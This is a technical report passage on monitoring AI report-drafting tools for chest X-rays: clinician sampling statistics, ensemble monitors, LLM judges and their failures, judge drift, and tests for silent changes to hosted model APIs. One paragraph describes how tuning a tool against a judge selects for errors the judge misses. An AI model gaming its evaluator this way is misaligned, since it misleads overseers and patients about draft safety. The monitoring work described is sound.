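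The monitor also has to choose how often it can afford to be wrong. A common choice is a 5% chance of a false alarm when nothing has changed, and an 80% chance of an alarm when the error rate has risen by an amount that matters. Let *p₀* be the normal error rate, *p₁* the higher rate the monitor wants to catch, and *N* the number of drafts reviewed. The error rate in the sample varies around the true rate *p* with a standard deviation of √(*p*(1−*p*)/*N*). To keep false alarms to 5%, the alarm threshold must lie 1.645 standard deviations above *p₀*. To catch the rise 80% of the time, it must lie 0.842 standard deviations below *p₁*. Both conditions hold at once when

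$$N = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2$$

*Sample sizes required*, from the US standards institute NIST, gives the same formula for defective factory products. Suppose reviewers normally find an error of some kind in 2% of drafts, and the hospital group wants to know if that has doubled to 4%. The two terms in the numerator are 0.230 and 0.165. Dividing their sum by the 0.02 increase and squaring the result gives 391 drafts. To detect a doubling of severe errors from 0.1% to 0.2%, the group would need to review 8,027 of the month's 10,000 drafts.

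In *Closing the Performance Gap Between AI and Radiologists in Chest X-Ray Reporting* (Sharma, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists reviewed reports on 600 chest X-ray studies without knowing who or what had written them, and three of the nine reviewed each study. They found critical errors in 4.6% of the drafts from MAIRA-X, a model developed by Microsoft and Mayo Clinic, and in 3.0% of the radiologist-written reports. Half the studies came from a set with many catheters and tubes, which are harder to report, so the rate in ordinary use is probably lower.

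| Doubling to detect | Drafts to review | Expected errors in the sample, normal month | Expected errors after the doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.6% to 9.2% | 164 | 7.5 | 15 |
| 2% to 4% | 391 | 7.8 | 16 |
| 1% to 2% | 793 | 7.9 | 16 |
| 0.1% to 0.2% | 8,027 | 8.0 | 16 |

The last two columns explain the sample sizes. Whatever the error rate, reviewers have to see about eight errors in a normal month before a doubling to sixteen looks clearly abnormal. Finding eight takes about 400 drafts if one in 50 contains an error, but about 8,000 if only one in 1,000 does.

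The formula approximates error counts with a bell curve, which is rough for counts this small. NIST suggests adding 1/(*p₁*−*p₀*) drafts, a correction that raises 391 to 441 and 8,027 to 9,027. The uncorrected figures are close when checked against exact binomial probabilities. With 391 drafts and an alarm at 13 errors, the monitor gets a false alarm in 5.4% of normal months and catches the doubling 79% of the time.

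Reading 391 drafts a month at three minutes each takes about 20 hours, which a hospital group could manage. Reading 8,027 takes about 400 hours, or the monthly working time of two and a half radiologists. The group could instead read 1,000 drafts a month for eight months, but by then the tool would have produced 80,000 drafts, about 160 of them with a severe error instead of the usual 80.

The number of drafts a monitor needs to review depends as much on the size of the change as on its severity. About 300 drafts would be enough to detect a tenfold jump in severe errors, from 0.1% to 1%, with an alarm at the second severe error. Detecting a modest rise from 4.6% to 6% would take about 1,500. Random sampling therefore works well for detecting that a tool has broken, but poorly for detecting that it has become slightly more dangerous. A monitor that repeats a test with a 5% false-alarm rate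 every month also has a 46% chance of at least one false alarm in a year of normal months.

These figures assume that reviewers are always right. If they wrongly marked 1% of sound drafts as severely wrong, a real doubling from 0.1% to 0.2% would appear as a rise from about 1.1% to 1.2%, which reviewing even 10,000 drafts couldn't reliably detect. A second clinician should confirm each severe error before anyone counts it. Clinicians can also disagree about what counts as an error. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (Abou Mrad, Conti and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which three urologists applied the same guidelines to the same consultations and reached only slight to fair agreement on which of an AI auditor's flags were meaningful.

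Radiologists' edits cover every draft, but they may be least likely to catch omissions. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) used an automated checker and found 0.27 errors per message in drafts that clinicians had used, against 0.69 in drafts they had discarded. But a few subtle kinds of error were slightly more common in the used drafts, including failures to tell the patient to seek more urgent care. Those differences were about one percentage point or less among only 132 used drafts, so they could easily be chance. Still, they fit the worry that a clinician is more likely to fix a sentence that looks wrong than to notice one that is missing.

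### Agreement with independent models

Software could reduce the reading by picking out doubtful cases. Fang, Johnston and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI*, tried this on a commercial, FDA-cleared device that looks for bleeding inside the skull on head CTs. The device returns a yes or no and marks suspicious slices. Its maker does not disclose its design or training data, so the researchers had only black-box access.

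Their Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) consists of five neural networks of different designs. The researchers trained all five to detect bleeding, using 18,370 public CT studies. Each network gives its own yes or no on every new scan, and the monitor counts how many agree with the device. Nobody has to label the new scans. The team tested the method on 2,919 scans from its own institution, Stanford, with these results:

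| | Device right | Device wrong |
|---|---|---|
| All five networks agreed with the device | 1,479 | 138 |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 |

At least one of the five networks disagreed in 454 of the device's 592 errors (77%). The device was wrong 8.5% of the time when all five agreed and 35% of the time when at least one disagreed. A radiologist who knew nothing about the device's internals could use that difference to decide which scans to review more carefully.

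The 138 unanimous failures, which Fang and colleagues describe as 4% of cases, are also 23% of the device's errors. The paper sorts cases by the device's answer, so its counts imply that 117 of the 138 were bleeds that the device and all five networks missed. Most of the 138 involved very faint bleeds or features that closely resembled bleeding. The researchers worry that full agreement on a wrong answer could give clinicians false confidence.

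The benefit also depended on how common bleeding was. When 5% of patients had a bleed, the monitor improved the accuracy of the device's positive calls by a relative 38%, with false alarms in 0.14% of cases. For negative calls, where a mistake means a missed bleed, accuracy improved by only 0.41% and false alarms occurred in 1.4% of cases. The researchers concluded that the false alarms outweighed the benefit for negative calls, but their comparison gives an unnecessary second look the same weight as a missed bleed, which few radiologists would accept. They also suggested tracking agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but did not test this.

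### What would have to change for free text

Yes-or-no answers can be compared directly, but two X-ray reports can differ in every sentence and mean the same thing. An ensemble for the drafting tool would therefore first need a way to compare meanings.

Comparing two reports automatically now looks feasible. *RadMatch* (Corbière, Machado and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to break both reports into single findings, such as "small left pleural effusion" or "no pneumothorax". The model then pairs findings about the same structure and abnormality, even if they contradict each other. Fixed rules and the model together grade each difference, for example in side, severity or certainty, and each finding gets one of four levels of urgency. Radiologists audited the results on 60 studies and confirmed 98.5% of the matches and 93.6% of the errors counted. The software works with an open-weight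 model on consumer hardware, so a hospital could run it without sending reports to another company.

The monitor would also need a new definition of agreement. If a report contains 20 findings and another model agrees with each one 95% of the time, independently, the two reports will agree completely in only 36% of cases (0.95²⁰). A monitor that flagged every disagreement would therefore flag most drafts. Instead, the monitor would have to score each finding separately and give a missed pneumothorax far more weight than a difference over mild arthritis. It would also need a rule for findings that a report omits, because a report that doesn't mention the ribs may mean that they are normal or that its author never checked them.

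The hardest requirement to meet is a set of good, independent report-writing models. Sharma and colleagues note that earlier chest X-ray models learned mainly from public collections such as MIMIC-CXR, so several may share the same gaps. Corbière and colleagues tested 13 models that write CT reports and found that most left more significant errors than a standard "normal" report filled in without looking at the scan. An ensemble of such models would mostly produce false alarms. The ten chest X-ray models did better, and several beat the normal report. Running the device's own model several times would take fewer resources than building an ensemble, but it can't expose an error that the model makes every time.

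A narrower design could avoid most of these problems. The hospital could keep EMM's yes-or-no networks, train a set of them for each of perhaps ten dangerous findings, and compare their outputs with the draft's description of those findings. Fang and colleagues found that the benefit of more training data began to level off at about 10,000 studies, so each set would need a large collection of labeled studies. The design would not detect an invented comparison with an old scan, but it could detect many pneumothoraces that the draft missed.

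### Language models that grade the device

A language-model judge grades another system's output against stated criteria. It needs a reference to compare the output with, which for imaging tools is usually the radiologist's signed report.

*A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance* (Flanders, Peng and colleagues, 2025) graded another commercial hemorrhage detector this way, on 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. Nine language models read the conclusion of each radiologist's report and recorded whether it described a bleed, and the study compared the detector's answers with those labels. Labeling by hand would have required reading nearly 30,000 reports.

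The detector's score depended on which models supplied the labels. Its Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.57 against the majority label of all nine models and 0.52 against GPT-4o's labels alone. The scans, the reports and the detector's answers were the same in both cases. The researchers conclude that a group of models is more reliable than one, which may be true, but the detector's higher score doesn't show that the majority's labels were more accurate.

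Two authors also read 1,726 of the reports, mainly ones where the detector and the language models disagreed. They excluded 236 (14%) as too ambiguous or incomplete to label. On the rest, the best models had an AUC of 0.78 and the smallest had 0.50, no better than guessing. These were unusually hard cases, so the models probably did better overall. The models often counted bruises on the scalp as bleeds inside the skull because the prompt specified only "intracranial".

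The radiologists could see the detector's answer while they dictated. If a radiologist accepted a wrong answer, the report would contain the same error and the judge would count the detector as right. This bias would be much worse for a drafting tool, because the signed report starts out as the tool's draft. Comparing the draft with the signed report shows only what the radiologist changed. To find the errors that radiologists overlook, the hospital would need some reports written by radiologists who had not seen the draft. A judge could then compare each of these reports with the tool's version.

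### Using a judge to choose what clinicians read

Even if nobody trusts a judge's verdicts, it can still be useful for selecting drafts for people to check. Suppose it catches 90% of severe errors and wrongly flags 1% of other drafts. If 10 of the month's 10,000 drafts contain a severe error, it will flag about 109 drafts, including nine of those ten. If severe errors double, clinicians who check every flag will find about 18. If an alarm is set to go off when they find 15 in a month, they would detect the doubling in 79% of months while reading fewer than 120 drafts, compared with about 8,000 for random sampling.

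This is the best argument that a monitor doesn't need internal access, but it depends on how many severe errors the judge actually catches and on that number staying the same from month to month.

LLM judges are much better at finding wrong statements than missing ones. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) took clinical notes based on recorded consultations and removed, added or altered one fact. They asked judges to score both the edited note and the original. Eight judge designs gave the edited note the lower score in 79% to 94% of pairs when a fact had been added or altered, but in only 50% to 63% when one had been removed, where guessing would give 50%. Rewording the prompt, having judges vote and optimizing the prompt automatically didn't solve the problem.

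Giving the judge specific facts to look for helped. Fox and colleagues had a model list the facts established in the consultation and then check whether each one appeared in the note. Done in separate steps, this caught 24.6% of notes with a missing fact and falsely flagged 2.7% of sound ones. A single long prompt that followed the same procedure caught 36.9% and falsely flagged 6.2%. If a judge for X-ray drafts did only as well as that prompt on severe errors, clinicians would have to read about 620 flagged drafts a month and would still catch a doubling in only 46% of months.

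The remedy is also harder to apply to X-rays. A transcript contains the facts that a note should record, but an X-ray must be interpreted before anyone can list its findings, so the monitor again needs an independent report or model. Omissions matter here because Sharma and colleagues found at least one in 12.7% of AI drafts and 8.0% of radiologists' reports, a wider gap than for errors within sentences. Human reviewers may have an advantage, since Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught planted omissions about as often as other errors.

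Judges of radiology reports have a similar weakness, even with a correct report for comparison. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) found that judges undercounted missing findings when a report lacked more than one. Most also counted too many errors in reports with fewer than six and too few in reports with more. A monthly chart based on such counts would make a real deterioration look smaller than it was. *Beyond Scalar Scores* (2026) found that judges often confused harmless rewording with clinically significant errors. RadMatch's results suggest that careful design can fix much of this. On one chest X-ray benchmark, it agreed with radiologists about as closely as they agreed with each other, though it still needs a reliable report for comparison.

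### Errors that judges share with the device and with each other

A judge may accept a mistake because it would have made the same one. In a pediatric evaluation that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, judges' ratings broadly matched physicians' on a graded safety scale. But when rating answers only as pass or fail, the judges passed 89% to 100% of those that physicians had rated unsafe.

Adding more judges helps less than one might expect because their mistakes overlap. If three judges are each right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently, a majority vote will be right about 90% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the vote will be right only 80% of the time. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) measured this overlap on general, nonclinical tasks by running one judge several times. On one task, the correlation between a judge's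 errors across runs was 0.94 to 0.97 for one family of models and 0.66 to 0.71 for another, where 1 would mean identical errors. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. In the pediatric evaluation, panels agreed with physicians no more closely than the best single judge did.

The overlap can grow if the manufacturer uses the judge to improve the tool, for example by trying 20 prompts and keeping the one with the highest score. Abou Mrad and colleagues warn that this selection favors errors the judge misses, so scores can rise while the drafts get no better or even get worse. They want clinicians who haven't seen the judge's scores to compare the new version with the old one on cases not used in development.

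The practical defense against shared errors is to have clinicians review some drafts that the judge passed, without telling them its verdict, which could bias their review. In a mammography study that Abou Mrad and colleagues cite, wrong AI suggestions roughly halved the accuracy of experienced radiologists.

### When the judge changes

Most judges are themselves hosted models, so they can change without notice. If the drafting tool's monthly score falls, the tool may have become worse or the judge may have become stricter. Abou Mrad and colleagues report that in one audit of three commercial scribes, giving the judge a new instruction raised the share of suspected errors it confirmed from 9.3% to 79.0%. A newer judge isn't necessarily better. Yang and colleagues compared four successive releases of one commercial model and found no reliable improvement from one to the next.

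*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) proposes a way to separate the two explanations. Before monitoring starts, people grade a fixed set of outputs, called anchors. The current judge then regrades anchors at regular intervals, mixed in with its ordinary work. The anchors and their human grades never change, so a shift in the gap between the judge's grades and the human ones means the judge has changed. In the running example, the hospital group could keep 200 old drafts that a panel of radiologists had graded. If the judge used to find errors in 20 of them and now finds errors in 35, the drafting tool didn't cause the increase.

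Li's method also limits the false alarms that come from checking the same test repeatedly. It works like a gambler who starts with $1 and bets, at each regrading, that the judge has changed. If the judge hasn't changed, the bets are fair, and the gambler's chance of ever reaching $20 is at most one in 20. Raising an alarm at $20 therefore keeps the risk of a false alarm to at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts. (Li uses a higher threshold because the method makes several such bets at once.) A second set of bets tests whether the ordinary scores have changed. The method attributes the change to the judge if the alarm for the anchors comes before the alarm for the ordinary scores, or within a set period after it.

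Li tested the method on general chatbot answers, then on text summaries. When the judge switched from one version of Gemini to another, the method detected the change in all 60 runs and never attributed it to the system under test. When a stricter prompt for the judge distorted the ordinary scores, the method correctly attributed the change to the judge in 110 of 120 runs on the chatbot answers and in all 240 on the summaries. A conventional test, repeated after every new score, gave a false alarm in 75% of runs in which nothing had changed. Li did not test the method on clinical text, where errors may be rarer and human grades less consistent. If the system and the judge change at about the same time, the method attributes the change only to the judge, which can hide a real problem with the system.

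A hospital can prevent silent changes to the judge by running an open-weight model on its own servers and fixing the version, prompt and settings. To detect an update to the drafting tool, the monitor would have to run old images through the tool again, because regrading old drafts won't reveal the change.

Anchors are also limited to showing whether the judge has changed on old cases. A judge that has always missed small nodules will keep missing them and still look stable. A judge may also do badly on kinds of patients that the anchors don't include. Abou Mrad and colleagues therefore recommend combining a fixed set with regular clinician review of fresh cases, including a random sample of those the judge passed.

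If clinicians read 300 passed drafts and find no severe errors, the true rate among passed drafts could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence), because 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. In the running example, that would allow almost 100 missed severe errors a month. Lowering the limit to 0.1% requires reading about 3,000 drafts without finding a severe error, which takes ten months at 300 a month. The monthly samples can be combined only if neither the judge nor the drafting tool changes during those ten months.

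## How can a monitor tell that the underlying model has changed?

A manufacturer that rents its model can't guarantee that the drafting tool will stay the same for ten months, even if it never changes its own software. The manufacturer can detect many changes from the model's outputs for a few dollars a year, but checking whether a change made the drafts more dangerous requires X-rays with known diagnoses and clinicians' time.

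### How a hosted model changes

A developer can replace a model's weights after further training, or compress them by storing each number less precisely so the model can run on cheaper hardware. It can also tighten a filter or rewrite the system prompt, the standing instructions it adds to every request. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that xAI's Grok ran with altered system prompts on three occasions in 2025. Changes can also be accidental, and the same paper describes infrastructure bugs at Anthropic that went undetected for weeks in 2025 and affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak.

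A developer can also retire a model. In *Auditing a Moving Target*, Facchini (2026) tested four models on startup funding decisions in September 2025 and went back to them a year later. Google and Mistral had retired theirs, and a hosting company had withdrawn DeepSeek's from the service Facchini had used. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available under the same name.

Facchini had requested a dated version of GPT-4.1 both times, with byte-identical prompts. The model still favored founders from elite universities, but the effect on the amount invested had shrunk to about four fifths of its original size. Facchini could not identify the cause, and the 2025 run did not record which version the API reported using.

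Two other studies found changes in supposedly fixed model versions. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), a model began refusing two veterinary questions between June and August. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) used a date-stamped version of GPT-4o to evaluate AI agents and measured its influence on their preferences. The influence was strong in May and exactly zero in all eight repeat runs in June. The paper calls a silent update the only plausible explanation, but a fault in the study's own software could also produce eight zeros.

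The best-known study is now mainly of historical interest. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and found large differences on several tasks. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) points out that these were explicitly different versions. The 2023 study therefore showed that an update can greatly change a model's behavior, but not that a fixed version changes without notice.

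### Measured effects on clinical tasks

Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A large language model for clinical outcome adjudication from telephone follow-up interviews*, had GPT-4 read transcripts of calls with patients in a heart disease trial and record whether each patient had died, gone to hospital, had surgery or taken medication. They tested it in September 2023, January 2024 and April 2025, and its sensitivity, specificity and agreement with the human reference all differed significantly between dates. In a running trial, a difference like that could look like a change in the patients.

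Other changes have improved performance or had mixed effects. GPT-4's score on multiple-choice practice questions for the UK medical licensing exam rose from 88.0% to 93.7% between June 2023 and December 2024, according to *The temporal changes in GPT-4 performance on UKMLA practice questions*. *Promise and pitfalls of AI chatbots in complex decision-making for thyroid nodules* tested three chatbots on the same 12 scenarios in April 2024 and March 2025. Gemini changed seven of its answers, Copilot five and ChatGPT four. Some answers moved closer to the guidelines and others moved further away.

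An average can hide reversed decisions on individual cases. In *Temporal Reproducibility of Fracture Interpretation in Forensic Radiography*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the same X-rays twice, a month apart, and changed its answer on about one in ten. Its accuracy rose, but its F1 score, which combines the share of fractures found with the share of positive calls that are right, fell by more than 13 points. Both can happen if a model reports fewer fractures and most of the bones are intact. Random variation may explain some of the reversals, so they don't prove that the model was updated.

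### Rerunning old X-rays

In the simplest test, which Innolitics proposed to FDA, the manufacturer would rerun the model on old X-rays every night and compare the new drafts with stored ones. *RADE* (2026) suggests tracking the share of requests whose outcome differs between versions, for example because the model now refuses to answer. For X-ray drafts, the outcome could be whether the draft reports each of several dangerous findings.

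This share is rarely zero, even without an update. In the 2023 ChatGPT study, answers from the same version disagreed with each other 2.8% and 7.0% of the time, according to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026). The manufacturer therefore has to measure the normal rate of disagreement first.

Suppose the monitor reruns 500 X-rays a night, and normally 25 of the new drafts (5%) differ from the stored ones in an important finding. An alarm set to go off at 40 differing drafts would do so by chance about once a year. If an update raised the rate to 10%, the alarm would have about a 94% chance of going off on the first night. By then the tool would have produced at most about 330 drafts with the changed model, compared with up to 30,000 if the manufacturer tested quarterly. But the reruns would total 15,000 a month, more than the 10,000 real X-rays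 the tool handles.

Hospitals can run this test too, because it uses the finished tool. It also detects changes in the manufacturer's own software. If a language model compares the drafts, its version needs to stay fixed as well.

Comparing individual drafts matters because a model can change while its total score barely moves. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) reports that compressing Llama 3 70B lowered its score on a general knowledge test from 78.2% to 77.8%.

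### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a test that ignores whether answers are right. The monitor collects about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from a reference model, and the same number from the live API. It then measures how similar two answers to the same prompt are by counting the positions where they have the same token. If the model hasn't changed, an old answer should resemble a new one as closely as it resembles another old one. With *k* as the similarity, *a* and *a′* as old answers, and *b* and *b′* as new ones, the test calculates

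$$D = \mathbb{E}[k(a,a')] + \mathbb{E}[k(b,b')] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[k(a,b)]$$

*D* is close to zero if nothing has changed. To find out how large *D* could get by chance, the software repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers together and recalculates it.

In simulations, the test had a median power of 77.4%, meaning it typically detected changes such as compression about three times in four. In summer 2024, it flagged 11 of 31 commercial services running Meta's Llama models as different from the weights Meta had published. Closed models have no public weights to compare with, so a manufacturer would have to collect its reference answers from the API. Ideally, it would do this while running the studies it will submit to FDA, because the model may already have changed by the time the device is on sale.

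The test had little power against the mildest form of compression. It also does badly when only some requests go to a different model. Cai and colleagues found that it did no better than chance when 20% of answers came from a compressed version. The fault at Anthropic affected 16% of requests at its peak, so a test like this might have missed it. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) warns that passing the test doesn't certify that a service runs the right model, because the result covers only the sampled prompts.

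Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, use even simpler questions. They ask a model to choose from a short list of options, such as numbers or colors, and repeat each of five questions 50 times. Models differ in which options they choose most often, so the pattern of choices works as a fingerprint. The method reliably detected when one of 16 recent models replaced another, but the researchers did not test small updates. Even minor changes in settings could trigger an alarm, and the test doesn't identify which kind of change caused it.

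### Prompts with two equally likely answers

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found a way to detect much smaller changes with far fewer requests. Setting a model's temperature to zero turns off random sampling, so the model should always return its most probable token. For a few prompts, however, two tokens are almost tied, and tiny numerical differences between runs decide which one appears. Even a slight change to the weights usually breaks the tie, and the model then returns the same token every time.

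The monitor first sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. Each later check needs only five of these prompts, sent three times each. On a benchmark of small, deliberate changes to nine open-weight models, this method had an AUC of 0.90 and cost $2.20 a year for hourly checks. Model Equality Testing had an AUC of only 0.61 at a similar cost.

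The researchers also monitored 53 commercial services once a day for 23 days and identified eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in the public change log of Together AI, a hosting company that had redirected requests for a small Mistral model to an entirely different model. The other seven had no such direct confirmation.

This method doesn't work on every service. The researchers found suitable prompts for 78% of the 131 services they searched. At two others, the API hid the model's reasoning, so they couldn't see the first token it produced. The monitor must also be able to set the temperature, and Facchini notes that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 doesn't accept that setting.

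### Tracking token probabilities

With gray-box access, a monitor can look for changes in the probabilities directly. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues send a model the single letter "x", request one token in reply and record the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens. These fluctuate slightly even when the model hasn't changed, so the researchers average several requests. If *āᵢ* is the old average for token *i*, *b̄ᵢ* the new one and *n* the number of tokens, the test statistic is

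$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \left|\bar{a}_i - \bar{b}_i\right|$$

The same kind of shuffling shows whether *S* is larger than chance would explain. The method could detect a single step of further training, although training that adjusts few parameters was harder to detect.

The researchers monitored 189 services hourly for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. They found none in the 19 OpenAI services they tracked. When they asked four hosting companies about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

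The main obstacle is availability, since only 23% of the services the researchers could reach through OpenRouter, a gateway to many model providers, returned log-probabilities. *Echoes within the Reasoning* (2026) reports that OpenAI's current interface still has an option for them. A provider can also block the method by refusing requests for very short outputs. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models accessed through OpenRouter.

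| Test | Access | New requests per check | How well it detects changes | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerunning 500 X-rays | Black-box | 500 | 94% chance of catching a doubling in changed drafts, from 5% to 10% (calculated above) | Depends on the tool |
| Model Equality Testing | Black-box | 250 | Median power of 77.4% | Under $1 per check |
| Choosing from a list (Miao and colleagues) | Black-box | 250 | Right in more than 99.5% of checks, for four models | $0.003 to $0.048 per check |
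| Tied prompts | Black-box, with temperature control | 15 | AUC of 0.90 | $2.20 a year for hourly checks |
| Log-probability tracking | Gray-box | 10 | AUC of 0.915 | $0.14 a year for one request an hour |

The last two rows come from slightly different sets of models, so the small difference in AUC means little. Token probabilities save about two dollars a year on the test, which is too little to justify a manufacturer demanding them. They are more useful when a model has no tied prompts.

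The last three tests could also miss an important change in the chest X-ray example. If the developer tightens a filter that blocks images of injured children, the model will still respond to "x" as before. A manufacturer should therefore run one of these tests and also rerun real X-rays, including the unusual cases.

### What the developer can confirm

Many APIs return a version label with each answer. It is easy to record, but the developer decides what counts as a new version, so the label may stay the same when the developer changes a filter or compresses the weights. Facchini's 2026 requests all returned the requested label, including those to GPT-4.1, whose behavior had changed.

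A hash, a short code calculated from a file, is more precise because changing even one weight produces a different code. A manufacturer that runs an open-weight model can calculate the hash and confirm that the file hasn't changed. With a hosted model, the manufacturer has to trust that the hash the developer sends comes from the file the developer is running.

Hardware attestation could remove most of the need for that trust. The developer runs the model in a protected part of the processor, which signs a statement identifying the software and weights it loaded. The manufacturer compares this statement with the approved version, without needing test prompts or having to allow for random variation. Cai and colleagues tried this with a small Llama model on an Nvidia chip. Protection reduced tokens per second by about 3% with 64 simultaneous requests and by 15% with one.

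Attestation works only if the developer offers it and someone can verify the approved software and weights. It also does not cover a filter that runs outside the protected area. Purely mathematical proofs would not need special hardware, but Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues note that one such method takes several minutes per proof for a medium-sized model.

### Why a changed model may be no less safe

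If an update made the drafting tool write "no evidence of pneumothorax" instead of "no pneumothorax", Model Equality Testing would probably raise an alarm, although the drafts would be just as safe. The test could raise the same alarm if a different update made the tool miss 20% of pneumothoraces instead of 10%, and its result would not show which update was dangerous.

Drafts can also get worse when the model has not changed. If the hospital buys portable X-ray machines and the tool reads their images badly, more drafts will contain mistakes, but every test for a changed model will correctly show no change.

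On a coding task, Gao and colleagues found that the difference between two sets of answers was only moderately related to the difference in accuracy (*R²* = 0.392, where 1 is a perfect relationship). Some pairs of models were about equally inaccurate but made different mistakes.

The manufacturer needs X-rays with known diagnoses to tell the harmless update from the dangerous one. About 70 X-rays that show a pneumothorax would give it roughly an 80% chance of detecting a rise in misses from 10% to 20%, by the sample-size formula used earlier for clinician review. This takes little extra work because doctors have already made the diagnoses. However, the manufacturer has to repeat the test for every dangerous finding, and the test covers only the kinds of patients in the set. Clinicians would find the problem with the portable machines only by reviewing recent drafts. *RADE* similarly recommends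 testing each update on both a permanent set and a fresh one.

It is sensible to run a quick test every day and run more demanding ones when an alarm goes off. Clinician review has to continue on its own schedule, because patients and equipment change without setting off any alarm. If the new version is worse, the manufacturer can go back to the old one only if the developer still offers it.

### Pinning, notice and retirement

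Pinning means requesting a dated version of a model instead of a general name that the developer can point to something newer. It should prevent a switch to new weights, but *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* notes that behavior can still change when the weights are pinned. API users generally can't pin the filters, hardware and other software around the model.

Facchini reviewed the documentation, policies and contracts of six firms and found notice periods from zero to six months. Anthropic's policy in 2025, for example, was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a publicly released model. The firms made these promises in documentation that they could edit at any time, and in both cases that Facchini could check, the provider gave less notice than it had promised.

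Sixty days is a short time to replace the model in a medical device. FDA aims to decide on a 510(k) within 90 days of review, and the manufacturer has to test the new model before submitting one. A PCCP that covers the replacement could avoid the new submission, but the manufacturer would still have to test the model.

Model versions also don't last long. Mistral retired the version in Facchini's study after about 18 months, and Google shut down its version after 16 months. Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash in August 2026. Eight weeks later, it began sending requests for that model to version 3.8. Google documented the change, but a manufacturer that didn't read the notice would have had a different model in its device under the same name.

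A replacement model may be worse at the task. *The Moving Target* (2026) compared successive generations of open-weight models on trust benchmarks, and the newer generation scored lower in 19 of 40 comparisons. Smaller differences can also break a device. In an informal test of several Claude models, *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that one newer version wrapped its output in extra data, which could stop a program that expects a fixed format. *Benchmarking Open-Source Large Language Models for Breast Ultrasound Report Processing* found that newer models did not reliably perform better, and suggests freezing versions and testing again before any upgrade.

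Innolitics advises manufacturers to negotiate pinning and notice of changes now. Given the failures described above, a useful contract would include:

- a pinned version that stays available until a date written in the contract itself
- advance notice of changes to compression, system prompts, filters and routing, as well as to weights
- a version label that changes whenever any of these do
- several months in which the old and new versions are both available, so that the manufacturer can compare them on the same X-rays

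Device makers rarely publish their supplier contracts, so it is unclear how many have obtained such terms. A small company that can't get these terms could host an open-weight model, which *Swedish Medical LLM Benchmark* suggests as a way to reduce the risk of unannounced changes. The company would then have to run the servers and might have to accept a weaker model.

The manufacturer should also decide in advance what happens when a model version is retired. In 2025, Microsoft's Azure service let customers choose whether a retired model would be replaced automatically or stop working. For the chest X-ray tool, stopping is safer because radiologists can write reports without a draft, but they can't tell from reading a draft that it came from an untested model.

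## Do token probabilities and hidden states reveal errors that the text hides?

Tests that detect whether a model has changed can't identify which of last month's 10,000 drafts are wrong, but the model's token probabilities or hidden states might. If the model gave "no" a probability of only 0.55 in "no pneumothorax", a radiologist would probably want to look at the X-ray again, but the printed sentence looks the same as it would at 0.99.

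Several teams have built error detectors from token probabilities and hidden states. In a 2026 comparison on endoscopy images, a detector that used hidden states beat eight other detectors by a wide margin, but it was the only one trained on labeled examples. On chest X-ray reports, a detector trained on text alone did about as well as one trained on hidden states. Hidden states seem to contain more information about errors than token probabilities do, but it is less clear whether they add much to what a trained detector can get from the text.

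### Four ways to score an answer

A monitor with black-box access can run the model again on the same X-ray and compare the drafts. Let *s* be a sentence in the original draft and *y*⁽¹⁾ to *y*⁽ᴺ⁾ the new drafts. A separate language model estimates the probability *c* that each new draft contradicts *s*, and the average is the score:

$$\text{Disagreement}(s) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} c\big(s, y^{(n)}\big)$$

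One version of the SelfCheckGPT method works this way. RadFlag, designed for radiology, instead checks how often the new drafts support the sentence. Both assume that fabricated claims vary more from draft to draft than accurate ones do. In the running example, generating ten new drafts per X-ray would add 100,000 requests a month.

With gray-box access, the monitor can measure the model's hesitation at each token. If *pₜ(v)* is the probability of token *v* at position *t*, the entropy at that position is

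$$H_t = -\sum_{v} p_t(v)\,\log p_t(v)$$

If the model gives "no" a probability of 0.97 and "small" a probability of 0.03, the entropy is 0.13. If each has 0.5, it is 0.69. A detector can then take the mean or the maximum over the *T* tokens of the answer:

$$\text{AvgEnt} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H_t \qquad\qquad \text{MaxEnt} = \max_{t} H_t$$

In a long draft, the mean entropy can hide one very uncertain word. Two similar scores, AvgProb and MaxProb, use the negative logarithm of the chosen token's probability instead of entropy. With an API that returns probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, a monitor can compute AvgProb and MaxProb but can only approximate entropy.

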